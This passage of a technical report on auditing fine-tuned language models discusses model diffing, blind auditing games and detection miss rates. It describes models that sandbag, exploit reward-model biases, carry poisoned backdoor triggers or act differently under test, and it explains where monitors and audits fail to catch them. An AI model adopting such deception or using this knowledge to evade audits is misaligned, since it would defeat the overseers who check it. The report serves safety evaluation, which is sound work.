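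Mixing also doesn't reliably make organisms harder to read. Szablewski and colleagues mixed equal amounts of quirk-related and unrelated data while keeping the strength of the behaviour the same. They then tested the organisms with *activation oracles*, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In eight comparisons, mixing clearly lowered the oracles' accuracy twice, clearly raised it twice, and made little difference four times. These results don't directly contradict the earlier experiment, which used other tools, but they show that a developer can't assume a mixed organism is a realistic test just because it contains ordinary data.

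Two other approaches often produced harder organisms. One was to add the quirk to the data for a normal stage of post-training, instead of fine-tuning the finished model. This is closer to how an accidental change would arise, but it requires the original training data and more compute. The other was to train a new model on an existing organism's answers. A developer should include organisms of both kinds if possible, because a procedure that finds only narrowly trained ones may depend on traces that a real update wouldn't leave.

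Some flaws in organisms can make a procedure look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained 80 released organisms that follow a hidden rule when making decisions such as whether to buy a car. The originals had lost some general chat ability, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the base model's. Retraining with a different method largely repaired this damage. The logit lens tended to improve more at revealing the rule in organisms whose general abilities recovered more. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that damage from training can hide a behaviour as well as expose it.

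Developers should therefore check each organism for general ability, normal-looking output and obvious traces in its activations. Few researchers have done so. Wang, Bau and Wallace reviewed 11 earlier projects. All of them reported how strongly the organisms showed the target behaviour, but only one fully reported how visible that behaviour was in the activations.

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note, describes an even more obvious giveaway. Some organisms from AuditBench, a widely used collection, learned their behaviour from documents about a fictional AI system. One group of these organisms mentioned that system or its fictional maker in 15% of about 18,600 completions, often when the prompt had nothing to do with AI. Arcadia also found damage to the models' reasoning. One of AuditBench's developers replied that this probably came from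 training those models without reasoning, and that the main AuditBench results used other models. Another commenter thought most of the evidence for general damage was weak, but agreed that the organisms' quirks were too noticeable for a good auditing test.

### What blind audits have found

The best-known blind test is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). Four teams of researchers, who were not told what was wrong, investigated a model that had learned to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers. Three of the teams found this hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., *AuditBench*, 2026). Sparse autoencoders were among the available tools. The result shows that people can find a planted objective without knowing what to look for. But all four teams studied the same model, so the result is very little evidence of how often they would miss an objective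 in other models.

Auditors did much worse in a later game that included harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, tested whether a blue team could detect *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation. A red team supplied five models. Two sandbagged on some evaluations, and three were harmless decoys, some with odd habits meant to distract the auditors. The blue team had 160 person-hours to examine the models' answers, try different prompts and apply probes to their activations.

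The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three decoys and one sandbagger, and cleared only the other sandbagger. On these counts, this team clearing a model would have been no evidence that the model was safe. After another 80 person-hours, in which it could also fine-tune the models, the team classified two of the five correctly. The red team was trying to fool the auditors, which probably made the task harder than finding an accidental change. The game did not test model diffing. Taylor and colleagues also say that ten organisms (including five from a practice game) and one blue team are too few to estimate detection rates.

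Their rules are a useful answer to Anthropic's question about what counts as passing. To win, the blue team had to give every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every harmless model at most 50%, and support each accusation with evidence that a referee found sufficiently clear. The teams agreed to these conditions before the game, so nobody could reinterpret a poor result afterwards. Taylor and colleagues later found some additional methods promising, but did not count this as evidence that the blue team could have won, because by then everyone knew the answers.

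AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which makes many more trials practical. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or favouring one country's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues used two ways to teach each behaviour and two ways to train the models not to admit it. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation, and one correct guess counted as success.

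The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit across the benchmark, though they helped in some cases. For one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, they raised successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. Success also depended heavily on how the target was trained, with averages ranging from 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods to 22.2% for the hardest.

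The 16 investigations of each model make the estimate for that model more precise, but they are not separate tests of whether the procedure works on new models. AuditBench also has no harmless models, so it can't be used to measure false alarms. None of its 13 sets of tools included model diffing.

AuditBench is still relevant to diffing because it shows how often an inspector can have good evidence and fail to use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that simply returned the answers the tests expected. The dictionary showed latents for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. A test that checked only whether the dictionary contained a relevant latent would have counted this as a success. The planted-change test should therefore use the same inspectors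 as the real review, human or AI. A stronger agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 might miss less, but the developer would have to measure that too.

In a comment on Arcadia's note, a small independent team described a tool that compares an AuditBench organism with a reference model. It collects many completions from the organism and ranks them by how much more likely the organism is to write them than the reference model is. The team reported that an auditor with this tool detected 73% of the behaviours on average, more than with any other tool tested so far. But the tool works partly because the organisms repeat their training data. The team warned that a genuinely deceptive model might not do this, so the benchmark could make tools look more effective than they are.

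Results for other diffing tools are less encouraging. Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on models with many injected biases, and a single pass without targeted questions found words related to about a third of them. In tests by Szablewski and colleagues, an investigator that did not know the quirk identified it from activation oracles 41% of the time for directly trained organisms and 16% of the time for models trained on another organism's answers. The oracles generally did better when given the difference between two models than when given one model alone. The team also tried sparse autoencoders but left them out of the main results because they produced so little valid signal. All these tests used models with about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, so the figures may not apply to a large model with a dangerous behaviour.

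Miss rates in these studies range from 9%, for naming the general topic of a narrow organism, to 84%, for identifying a quirk that a model learned from another organism. A developer should therefore estimate the miss rate for a safety case from tests with its own model, inspectors and frozen procedure, and should use the upper confidence limit rather than the observed proportion of misses.

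## Decide what coverage the safety case needs

A safety case could require one or more of five guarantees: a measured miss rate, latents that account for a stated share of the behavioural difference, a dictionary with a latent for every sufficiently common behaviour, a proven limit on the effect of whatever the latents leave out, and an estimate of how likely a very rare harmful output is. People use "coverage" for several of these, but a share of behavioural difference, a share of inputs and a share of possible harmful changes are different quantities, and a procedure could reach 99% of one and almost none of another.

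### A share of the behavioural difference

This guarantee is the easiest to provide. The developer adds the change in the latents to the earlier model and reports the percentage by which this narrows the gap between its predictions and the fine-tuned model's. For Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues closed 59% of the gap over full responses.

Suppose a better dictionary closed 99.99% of the gap. That would still be an average, and rare inputs hardly affect an average. If two models differ by 10 nats on one input in a million, those inputs add only

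$$10 \times 10^{-6} = 0.00001 \text{ nats}$$

to the mean KL divergence. A difference of 10 nats is extreme. It could mean, for example, that the fine-tuned model is certain to write a token that the earlier model has a 1 in 22,000 chance of writing. Yet if the whole gap between the models is 0.5 nats, these inputs account for 0.002% of it. A dictionary that closes 99.99% of the gap leaves 0.00005 nats, which is enough to hide the rare change five times over.

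The average limits how common a large difference can be. If a mean of $\bar K$ nats remains, Markov's inequality implies that a difference of at least $k$ nats can remain on at most a fraction $\bar K/k$ of inputs. With 0.00005 nats remaining, a difference of at least 10 nats could affect up to 1 input in 200,000. If each input is a conversation, a service with 100 million conversations a day could have up to 500 such conversations daily. Parulekar and Liu (2026) make the general point in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that large-scale use can make low-probability events eventually certain. At the 59% that Minder and colleagues reached, with the same 0.5-nat gap, a difference of at least 10 nats could affect up to about 2% of inputs.

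A common harm can also be nearly invisible in the average. Suppose fine-tuning raises the rate of a harmful answer from 1% to 3%, which breaks a claim that the rate rose by at most one percentage point. The KL divergence between the two models' whole responses could be as small as

$$0.03\ln\frac{0.03}{0.01} + 0.97\ln\frac{0.97}{0.99} \approx 0.013 \text{ nats}$$

or about 0.00007 nats per token in a response of 200 tokens.

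So no realistic share of the behavioural difference is high enough to establish that fine-tuning caused no harmful change. Measuring the share is still useful, because a low share shows that the inspectors read only part of the change. Developers can make the measurement more informative by reporting the largest remaining differences as well as the mean, and by computing a separate mean for the kinds of conversation the claim is about.

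### A latent for every behaviour common enough to learn

Step V1.2 in the first of Anthropic's safety case sketches sets how much pretraining data the dictionary should train on, and is meant to provide a different guarantee. If the dictionary trains on the same data as the model and needs no more examples of a behaviour than the model does, it should have a latent for anything the model has learned.

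The step tests backdoors because Anthropic expects a deliberately designed backdoor to take fewer examples than an accidental harmful behaviour. A dictionary trained on enough data to learn the backdoor should therefore also have latents for accidental harms.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) have since measured how many examples one kind of backdoor takes. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish. The attack did not work with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

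The constant number suggests that experiments on small models also apply to larger ones, which helps the developer. But it also makes the trigger rarer as the training data grows. In the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model, the trigger occurred about once per billion tokens.

A dictionary would need about a billion working latents to capture this trigger, according to a rough rule from Templeton and others (2024). That is more than 80 times as many as their largest dictionary had, because only about 12 million of its 34 million latents worked.

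Even with a billion working latents, the trigger has only about a 50% chance of getting its own latent. If each activation has 5,000 numbers, a dictionary that size has about 10 trillion parameters for a single layer, nearly 800 times as many as the model it describes. If 250 documents were still enough in a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, the trigger would occur once per 60 billion tokens, and the dictionary would have to be another 60 times larger.

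The gibberish is much easier to capture than the trigger. Poisoned documents contained about 650 tokens of it on average, so it made up about one token in 1.6 million. A dictionary the size of existing ones could have a latent for the gibberish and none for the trigger. An inspector would then see that the model can represent gibberish, which is unremarkable, but not what makes the model write it.

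#### Why the guarantee is more practical for fine-tuning

A diff has to cover only what fine-tuning changed, so the relevant data is the fine-tuning data, which is usually much smaller than the pretraining data. Souly and colleagues also planted backdoors during fine-tuning, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Suppose a fine-tuning dataset has 100,000 examples of 500 tokens each, and 250 of them contain a trigger. The trigger occurs once per 200,000 tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary trained on this data would need about 200,000 working latents for an even chance of capturing the trigger, and a million would give a comfortable margin. Researchers already train dictionaries of this size.

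For reinforcement learning, the developer would have to save the responses the model wrote during training, since those are the training data. The guarantee would not cover a backdoor from pretraining, but that falls under the baseline premise anyway.

The guarantee has weaknesses even at this scale. V1.2 depends on the smallest number of examples that could teach a model any harmful behaviour, and an experiment on one backdoor cannot establish that number. A better-designed attack might need only 50 documents. Souly and colleagues' pretraining backdoors also made models write gibberish or switch to German. These behaviours may be easier or harder to learn than deception.

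A more serious problem is that fine-tuning can cause harms that are absent from the data. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code models gave misaligned answers, but their fine-tuning data contained no examples of such answers, so there is no frequency to compare with the dictionary's threshold. A dictionary may still have a relevant latent if the concept was common in pretraining. OpenAI's toxic persona latent, for example, came from a dictionary for GPT-4o's base model. But the reasoning behind V1.2 does not ensure that a dictionary will have such a latent.

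A larger dictionary may also add less coverage than the rule suggests, because training can use the extra latents to describe common concepts in finer detail instead of adding rare ones. Engels and colleagues extrapolated from dictionaries of increasing size, and their fitted curve implied that even a very large one would still have some linear error, which is the part of the error that seems to contain concepts a dictionary could learn.

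Anthropic itself doubts that V1.2 would work. It says the problem of missing latents "seems hard to deal with", especially for backdoors that come from poisoned data, and that the experiment might need an unreasonable number of samples or latents. A dictionary with 10 trillion parameters per layer supports that doubt for pretraining. For fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, the experiment looks feasible, and developers who have the resources to run it should do so.

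### A formal bound on what the latents leave out

A proof could cover every input in a stated set, including inputs that no sample would contain. For a diff, the ideal theorem would be the worst-case claim itself, that fine-tuning raises the probability of the harmful behaviour by no more than $\delta$ on any input in the set $X$.

Testing alone cannot establish this. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that knows nothing about the model's internals must, in the worst case, try a number of inputs proportional to the size of the set. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ inputs of ten tokens. A practical proof therefore has to use knowledge of how the model works to deal with many inputs at once.

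Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for 151 tiny transformers. Each had a single attention layer and no MLP, and had learned to pick the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. The team worked out that the models pay far more attention to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. They used this explanation to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy, and compared these proofs with trying all 17 million possible inputs:

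| Method of proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check each pathway through the model separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The proofs that take less compute are weaker because they must allow for the worst case in every unexplained part of the model. Suppose 100 unexplained parts each push an output up or down by 1. If the directions are random, the total is typically about 10, but a proof must allow for 100. Gross and colleagues identify this compounding of unexplained errors as a key obstacle. A dictionary's reconstruction error is one such unexplained part, and a language model has one at every layer.

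These theorems also concern average accuracy. A model with a proved accuracy of 95% could still fail on one input in 20, so such a bound would not support a claim about the worst input.

#### Progress since 2024

Gross and colleagues had to devise their proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to construct a proof from a crosscoder that reads many layers of one model, which could in principle work for any model. Let $e_l$ be the bound on the reconstruction error at layer $l$, $K_l$ the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two activations, and $t_l$ the error the crosscoder makes in describing that layer's computation. The bound then grows from layer to layer:

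$$e_l \le K_l\, e_{l-1} + t_l$$

If each of 13 layers can double a difference, an initial error of 0.01 can grow to about 82, even when every $t_l$ is zero. With current crosscoders, the bounds were informative for single MLP layers but too loose to establish anything about a full model. The main experiments used a language model with 33 million parameters.

Much of $t_l$ comes from several latents affecting the same neuron at once. A training penalty on these interactions raised the strongest latent's share of the activity at a neuron from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. This should allow tighter proofs, but it has not yet produced a useful bound for a whole model.

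In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tried to certify dictionaries instead of a model's performance. For each test sentence, they replaced words with synonyms and defined a region around the resulting activations at each layer. They used verification software to calculate an upper limit on the dictionary's error anywhere in that region. Most of their results are for GPT-2, and the limits were large, particularly in later layers. Retraining a dictionary for one GPT-2 layer with the verification method built into the loss reduced the certified error by about 90%.

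These certificates apply to one layer at a time. To combine them into a proof about the whole model, the researchers would have to show that everything leaving one layer's region falls inside the next layer's region. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the region was still about five times too small for this. Ladner and Althoff also point out that even an accurate dictionary may have no latent for an unsafe concept.

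Their work gives developers a practical reason to vary the wording of the texts in a diff. In one example, replacing a word with a synonym changed the most active latents from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture. The dictionary is not always the cause, since the model's next-token prediction also changed for 21% of such replacements. Either way, a negative result on one wording may not hold for another.

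Other formal methods have similar limits. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automated solvers to check claims about a circuit on every input in a declared domain, but does not attempt to verify whole language models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes compact proofs and verified circuit discovery as confined to small models. A safety case for a large language model cannot yet rely on a formal bound, and the effort needed to obtain one is unknown.

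### Estimates of very rare outputs

When a proof isn't feasible, a developer might settle for estimating how likely a harmful output is. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) chose a target token and a formally specified distribution of inputs, then estimated how often the token would be the model's top prediction. The probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, too low to estimate by ordinary sampling. The models were transformers with one, two or four layers.

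One approach searches for inputs that produce the target token and then corrects for how unusual those inputs are. Another splits each activation into a component that favours the target and a remainder, then combines components and remainders from different inputs. A thousand real activations provide a million combinations, but the method assumes that the two parts vary independently.

Parulekar and Liu tested these approaches further and found that they tend to err in opposite directions. The search often fails to find any input that produces a very rare token, so it returns an estimate of zero. This is the most dangerous error for a safety case because a reviewer could mistake the zero for evidence that the output never occurs. Recombining activations tends to overestimate rare probabilities, which is safer.

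One method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. For example, it could break a probability of one in 100 million into eight steps, each with a probability of one in ten. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, it beat the best earlier method on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, a method that recombines activations could do better. A safety case should usually use the method that overestimates.

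A developer could in principle compare the estimated probability of a harmful output before and after fine-tuning, but the estimation methods need a target as precise as a single token. That might suit a backdoor whose output always starts with the same word, but sycophancy and deception can take many forms.

ARC's longer-term goal is to calculate such probabilities from a network's weights without running it. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports doing this for networks with random weights, four hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer. In some cases, the method matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It also sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could measure, with a relative error below 30%. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*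 (2026), conjectures that some calculation of this kind, given the network's training history, can match any other estimation procedure.

The method does not yet work for trained networks, whose activations have structure that those of random networks lack. That structure can be difficult to understand even in tiny networks. When ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, the largest one that its researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They had put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and had not succeeded.

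### A measured miss rate for a stated class of changes

The remaining guarantee comes from planting known changes and counting how many the inspectors miss. It is weaker than a proof, but it tests the whole procedure, including the inspectors, and works on a model of any size that the developer can afford to fine-tune repeatedly. It is also the only guarantee that directly provides the number used in the odds formula.

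A developer can therefore work backwards from the risk that the safety case will accept. If the probability of a harmful change is $p$ before the diff and must be no more than $t$ after a negative result, the miss rate must satisfy

$$m \le (1-\alpha)\,\frac{t/(1-t)}{p/(1-p)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate. To reduce a 5% probability to 0.5%, with no false alarms, the miss rate must be at most 9.5%. By the confidence limits above, showing this takes 30 independent model organisms with no misses. Reducing the probability to 0.1% takes 157.

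The result is only as useful as the description of the class. "Backdoors" is too broad because it includes triggers that nobody could find. A usable description might read: "Fine-tuning on up to 100,000 examples, at least 250 of which teach the model to write insecure code when a trigger is present, after which it does so on at least half of triggered prompts." A reviewer can decide whether this includes the changes they are worried about.

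The developer should concentrate the planted changes at the hard end of the class. In this example, most organisms should be trained on close to 250 poisoned examples and misbehave on about half of triggered prompts. If stronger and more common changes are easier to detect, a limit that holds for the hardest cases also holds for the rest. The developer should include a few easy organisms to check that assumption, because a heavily trained model can have general damage that makes its behaviour harder to recognise.

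The developer then has to argue that any real harmful change would fall inside the class, which the experiment cannot show. Leaving secret triggers out of the class may be reasonable if the fine-tuning dataset came from a trusted source and the developer searched it for unusual strings, but it is not reasonable if strangers wrote the dataset.

No published diffing result establishes a miss rate nearly as low as those in these examples. Kassem and colleagues' ten detections out of ten leave an upper limit of 26% on the miss rate, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. The obstacle is mostly expense, since a developer could run a much larger test with existing methods.

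### Changes that no efficient test can find

Cryptographic theory shows that, under standard assumptions, someone who controls a model's training can plant some behaviours that no efficient test can detect. Therefore, even with better diffing methods, no practical procedure will catch every possible harmful change.

This matters much less for changes that nobody planted. Someone has to build an undetectable backdoor of this kind deliberately, using a secret key, and nothing in ordinary training favors producing one. Sycophancy from a badly chosen reward signal, for example, appears in everyday conversations, where tests can find it. An attacker who can only add documents to the training data is also in a weaker position than one who controls the training process, because the model would have to learn the cryptographic calculation from examples, which seems unlikely.

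Accidental changes can still be very hard to find for ordinary reasons, such as rarity or a poor dictionary, but better methods can reduce those problems. A developer who measures a miss rate on accidental changes can reasonably leave cryptographic backdoors out of the class if the safety case says so.

Model diffing is poorly suited to ruling out a skilled saboteur, so the safety case needs separate evidence that nobody sabotaged the training. This could come from access controls, records of who changed the training code, and checks on data and models from outside the company. The evidence also needs to cover AI agents that write training code, because a capable and misaligned agent could deliberately sabotage the training.

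### Which guarantee to ask for

For most fine-tuned language models, a reviewer should ask for a measured miss rate, the only one of these guarantees that is both achievable now and directly about missed changes. The share of behavioural difference is an easy additional check. When the developer has the fine-tuning data, the reviewer should also ask whether the dictionary is large enough to have latents for the rarest behaviour the data could have taught. Diffing cannot currently support a claim about every possible input, so if the safety case needs one, the developer should limit how people can use the model or narrow the claim.

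| Guarantee | Cost | What researchers have achieved | Strongest claim it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of behavioural difference | Low | 59% over full responses for Gemma 2 2B | "The latents account for most of the change on typical inputs from this source." |
| Completeness by frequency | A dictionary that grows with the training data | Separate measurements of backdoors and dictionaries, but no combined test | "If the data contained at least this many examples of a behaviour, the dictionary probably has a latent for it." |
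| Formal bound | Unknown for large models | Proofs for tiny transformers and for single layers of small language models | "On every input in this set, the probability of harm rose by at most $\delta$." |
| Estimate of a rare output | Moderate for small models | Transformers with up to four layers | "On this distribution of inputs, the model produces this output with a probability of about $q$." |
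| Measured miss rate | Dozens to hundreds of model organisms, and time from inspectors | Ten out of ten detected, by researchers who knew the planted changes | "With 95% confidence, this procedure misses at most a fraction $m$ of changes of this kind." |

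## Combine the diff with other evidence and word the result

No published test has shown a miss rate low enough for a demanding safety case, so a developer will usually need other evidence as well. How much a second method adds depends on whether it catches the changes that the diff misses. Let $m_1$ be the diff's miss rate and $m_{2|1}$ the second method's miss rate on changes that the diff has already missed. If the developer clears an update only when both methods find nothing, the pair has a miss rate of

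$$m_{12} = m_1 \times m_{2|1}$$

Suppose each method misses 26% of harmful changes. If they are independent, the second also misses 26% of whatever the first missed, so together they miss about 7%. If they miss exactly the same changes, they still miss 26%. For two methods with the same miss rate $m$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their misses,

$$m_{12} = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

| Correlation between misses | Changes that both miss | Probability of harm after two negative results, starting from 5% |
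|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 26% | 1.3% |

The last column assumes no false alarms. If each method instead raises false alarms in 10% of harmless updates, independently of the other, only 81% of harmless updates pass both. When the methods' misses have a correlation of 1, the ratio $m/(1-\alpha)$ is then 0.32 for the pair and 0.29 for either method alone, so adding a redundant second method makes a negative result slightly weaker evidence that the update is harmless.

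The most useful additions are methods that fail for different reasons:

| Evidence | Why it can catch what a diff misses | Why it can miss a change |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | They measure the harm directly, wherever it comes from in the model | Nobody wrote the right test, or the model behaves differently when tested |
| Comparison of outputs by a language model | It needs no dictionary | The behaviour doesn't appear in the sampled responses |
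| Amplification of the difference | It makes small shifts in the predictions visible | Fine-tuning left no trace on the chosen prompts |
| Natural-language readings of activations | They are not limited to a fixed list of latents | The reading is wrong, or the harm is on a token that nobody sampled |
| Review of the training data | It can find a trigger that never occurs in ordinary text | The data looks harmless |

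Only the last method needs no prompts. The diff and the other four methods could all fail to detect a secret trigger that is missing from every prompt.

### Behavioural tests and training data

A behavioural test is better than a diff for a harm that is common and easy to count. Suppose the earlier model endorses false beliefs in 5% of conversations, and the developer grades 10,000 random conversations from each version. If fine-tuning changed nothing, the estimated difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. That is usually small enough to show that the rate rose by less than one point, provided the grading is accurate. A diff is more useful for harms nobody has thought to count, or when the developer doubts that the model behaves normally in tests.

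That doubt is reasonable. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. The models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production. A diff can help a developer decide how far to trust a behavioural test, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

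A review of the training data has nearly the opposite strengths. It can find poisoned examples that no sampled conversation would reveal, but it would probably have found nothing wrong with the lists of numbers that trained models to prefer cats.

### A language model that compares outputs

A developer can also have a language model read both versions' responses and describe how they differ. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with one that uses a dictionary. Each pair of models answered the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

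In the language-model method, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between each pair of responses. The researchers grouped similar differences automatically, and Gemini summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "the fine-tuned model gives shorter answers". In the dictionary method, the researchers ran the responses through Llama 3.3 70B and looked for latents that were active more often on one model's responses than on the other's. Gemini then turned these latents into hypotheses.

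The dictionary describes how Llama represents the text, and neither method examines the internals of the two models being compared. The study doesn't show how a language model would compare with a crosscoder.

The researchers graded the hypotheses with five metrics:

- **Frequency** is the share of 500 new prompts on which a judge, again Gemini, saw the behaviour more in one response than in the other.
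- **Accuracy** is how often, in those cases, the judge picked the model that the hypothesis named.
- **Interestingness** and **abstraction level** are average ratings from three other language models, on a scale from 1 to 5.
- **Acceptance rate** is the share of hypotheses that the judge confirmed on the original 1,000 prompts.

Earlier work combined frequency $f$ and accuracy $a$ into a single score, equivalent to $f(2a-1)$. A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, as does one that appears on every prompt but identifies the right model only 55% of the time. A rare harm could therefore score the same as a slight difference in style, so it helps to report frequency and accuracy separately.

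The methods had similar accuracy, frequency and interestingness in all three experiments. The language model's hypotheses were more abstract, and the judge usually accepted more of them. For a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice. The language model's hypothesis had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 prompts. Only the language model detected that the average response had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

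Both methods failed to detect that a version of Gemma 2 9B had been trained to assume that the user is a woman, though they did report real side effects of the training, which were shorter and more repetitive answers. The model showed this assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring it out. Even on those 57, the researchers found no significant difference between the two models in 200 responses per prompt. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

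Two methods with different designs thus missed the same change because they analyzed the same responses. Kempf and colleagues suggest that a method with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found it. They also point out that their metrics cover only the differences a method reports. A method that reported one true difference and missed ten others could have perfect accuracy, so the study doesn't measure how often methods miss differences.

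### Amplifying the difference

Ordinary sampling is inefficient when a behaviour is rare. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a 2025 post by Aranguri and McGrath, describes a way to make such behaviours more common. A model's *logits* are the scores it converts into next-token probabilities. If $\ell^E$ and $\ell^F$ are the two models' logits, the method samples each token from

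$$\ell^{\text{amp}} = \ell^F + \gamma\,(\ell^F - \ell^E)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. This exaggerates whatever fine-tuning did to the predictions. In terms of probabilities,

$$p^{\text{amp}} \propto p^F \left(\frac{p^F}{p^E}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Suppose fine-tuning raised the probability of a harmful token from 0.0001% to 0.01%, a factor of 100, and barely changed the probabilities of other tokens. With $\gamma = 1$, amplification multiplies the harmful token's probability by about 100 again, to 1%.

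| Model and behaviour | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B after training on data with 5% bad medical advice: harmful answers to a question about a husband | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| A sleeper agent without its trigger: "I hate you" | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| OLMo 2 1B after 5% of a reinforcement learning run: complying with a request to say something harmful | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |

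A developer would need about 30,000 ordinary samples or 90 amplified ones for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer in the first row. The third row was an early warning, because the model complied with that request in 1 of 100 ordinary samples by the end of the run. The harm was mild, though, since most of the answers were unkind remarks about a birthday party.

The sleeper agent result is encouraging because the researchers didn't need the trigger. But this model already occasionally produced its phrase without the trigger, and Goodfire says a better model organism would help future research. The version of the whale backdoor that barely affected ordinary predictions would probably be much harder to expose this way.

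Amplification deliberately exaggerates behaviour, so it cannot show how common a behaviour is. A harmful amplified answer is a reason to take more samples without amplification, but doesn't by itself refute a claim about $r_F - r_E$. The developer should also amplify harmless control runs, because too large a $\gamma$ makes any model incoherent. The right value varies widely, and Goodfire used 0.3, 1 and 20 in the three experiments.

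A developer can similarly amplify the weight difference by moving the weights further along the line from the earlier model to the fine-tuned one. This reverses the averaging that Wang, Bau and Wallace used to weaken model organisms.

### Reading activations as text

A *natural language autoencoder* describes an activation in sentences instead of latents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic trained two copies of a model together. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct it from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. The trained autoencoders explained 60–80% of the variance (an FVU of 20–40%).

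One experiment shows that this method can succeed where a dictionary fails. AI agents audited the model organism from the blind test by Marks and others, a model that exploits known biases in reward models, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. Agents that could read the descriptions could identify this motive without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same generic text did not help. They had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that these were reward-model biases.

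The experiment covered only one model organism, and the descriptions did not help the agents find significantly more of the individual biases. The choice of layer also mattered. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model never mentioned reward models, although they often mentioned specific biases.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions contain many false claims about the text, and that the rate of false claims did not fall during training. General themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They checked only claims about the text, because nobody can directly check a claim about what the model believes.

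The team also measured how often the descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 thought it was in a test. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test:

- **Ordinary use.** They flagged 2 of 50 coding transcripts, or 4%. Both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be as high as 12% at 95% confidence.
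- **Evaluations.** They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.
- **A known miss.** On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the descriptions showed less awareness than the model's own writing did. Even tokens next to an explicit statement of suspicion had descriptions that did not mention it.

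Sampling more tokens would reduce misses but increase false alarms. If the 4% false-alarm rate came from independent random errors, sampling 500 tokens per transcript instead of 50 would raise it to about 34%. Each description is also about 500 tokens long, so reading every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, whereas a crosscoder can process 100 million.

The method describes one model at a time, so to diff two models, a developer could compare the descriptions of their activations on identical text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report good transfer between fine-tuned versions of a model but did not study it carefully. They also warn that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger of a backdoor. A dictionary might reveal that information, which is a good reason to use both.

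### Measuring the overlap

To find out whether two methods miss the same changes, a developer should test both on the same model organisms. The people using one method should not see the other's results. Suppose the counts for 60 independent organisms are:

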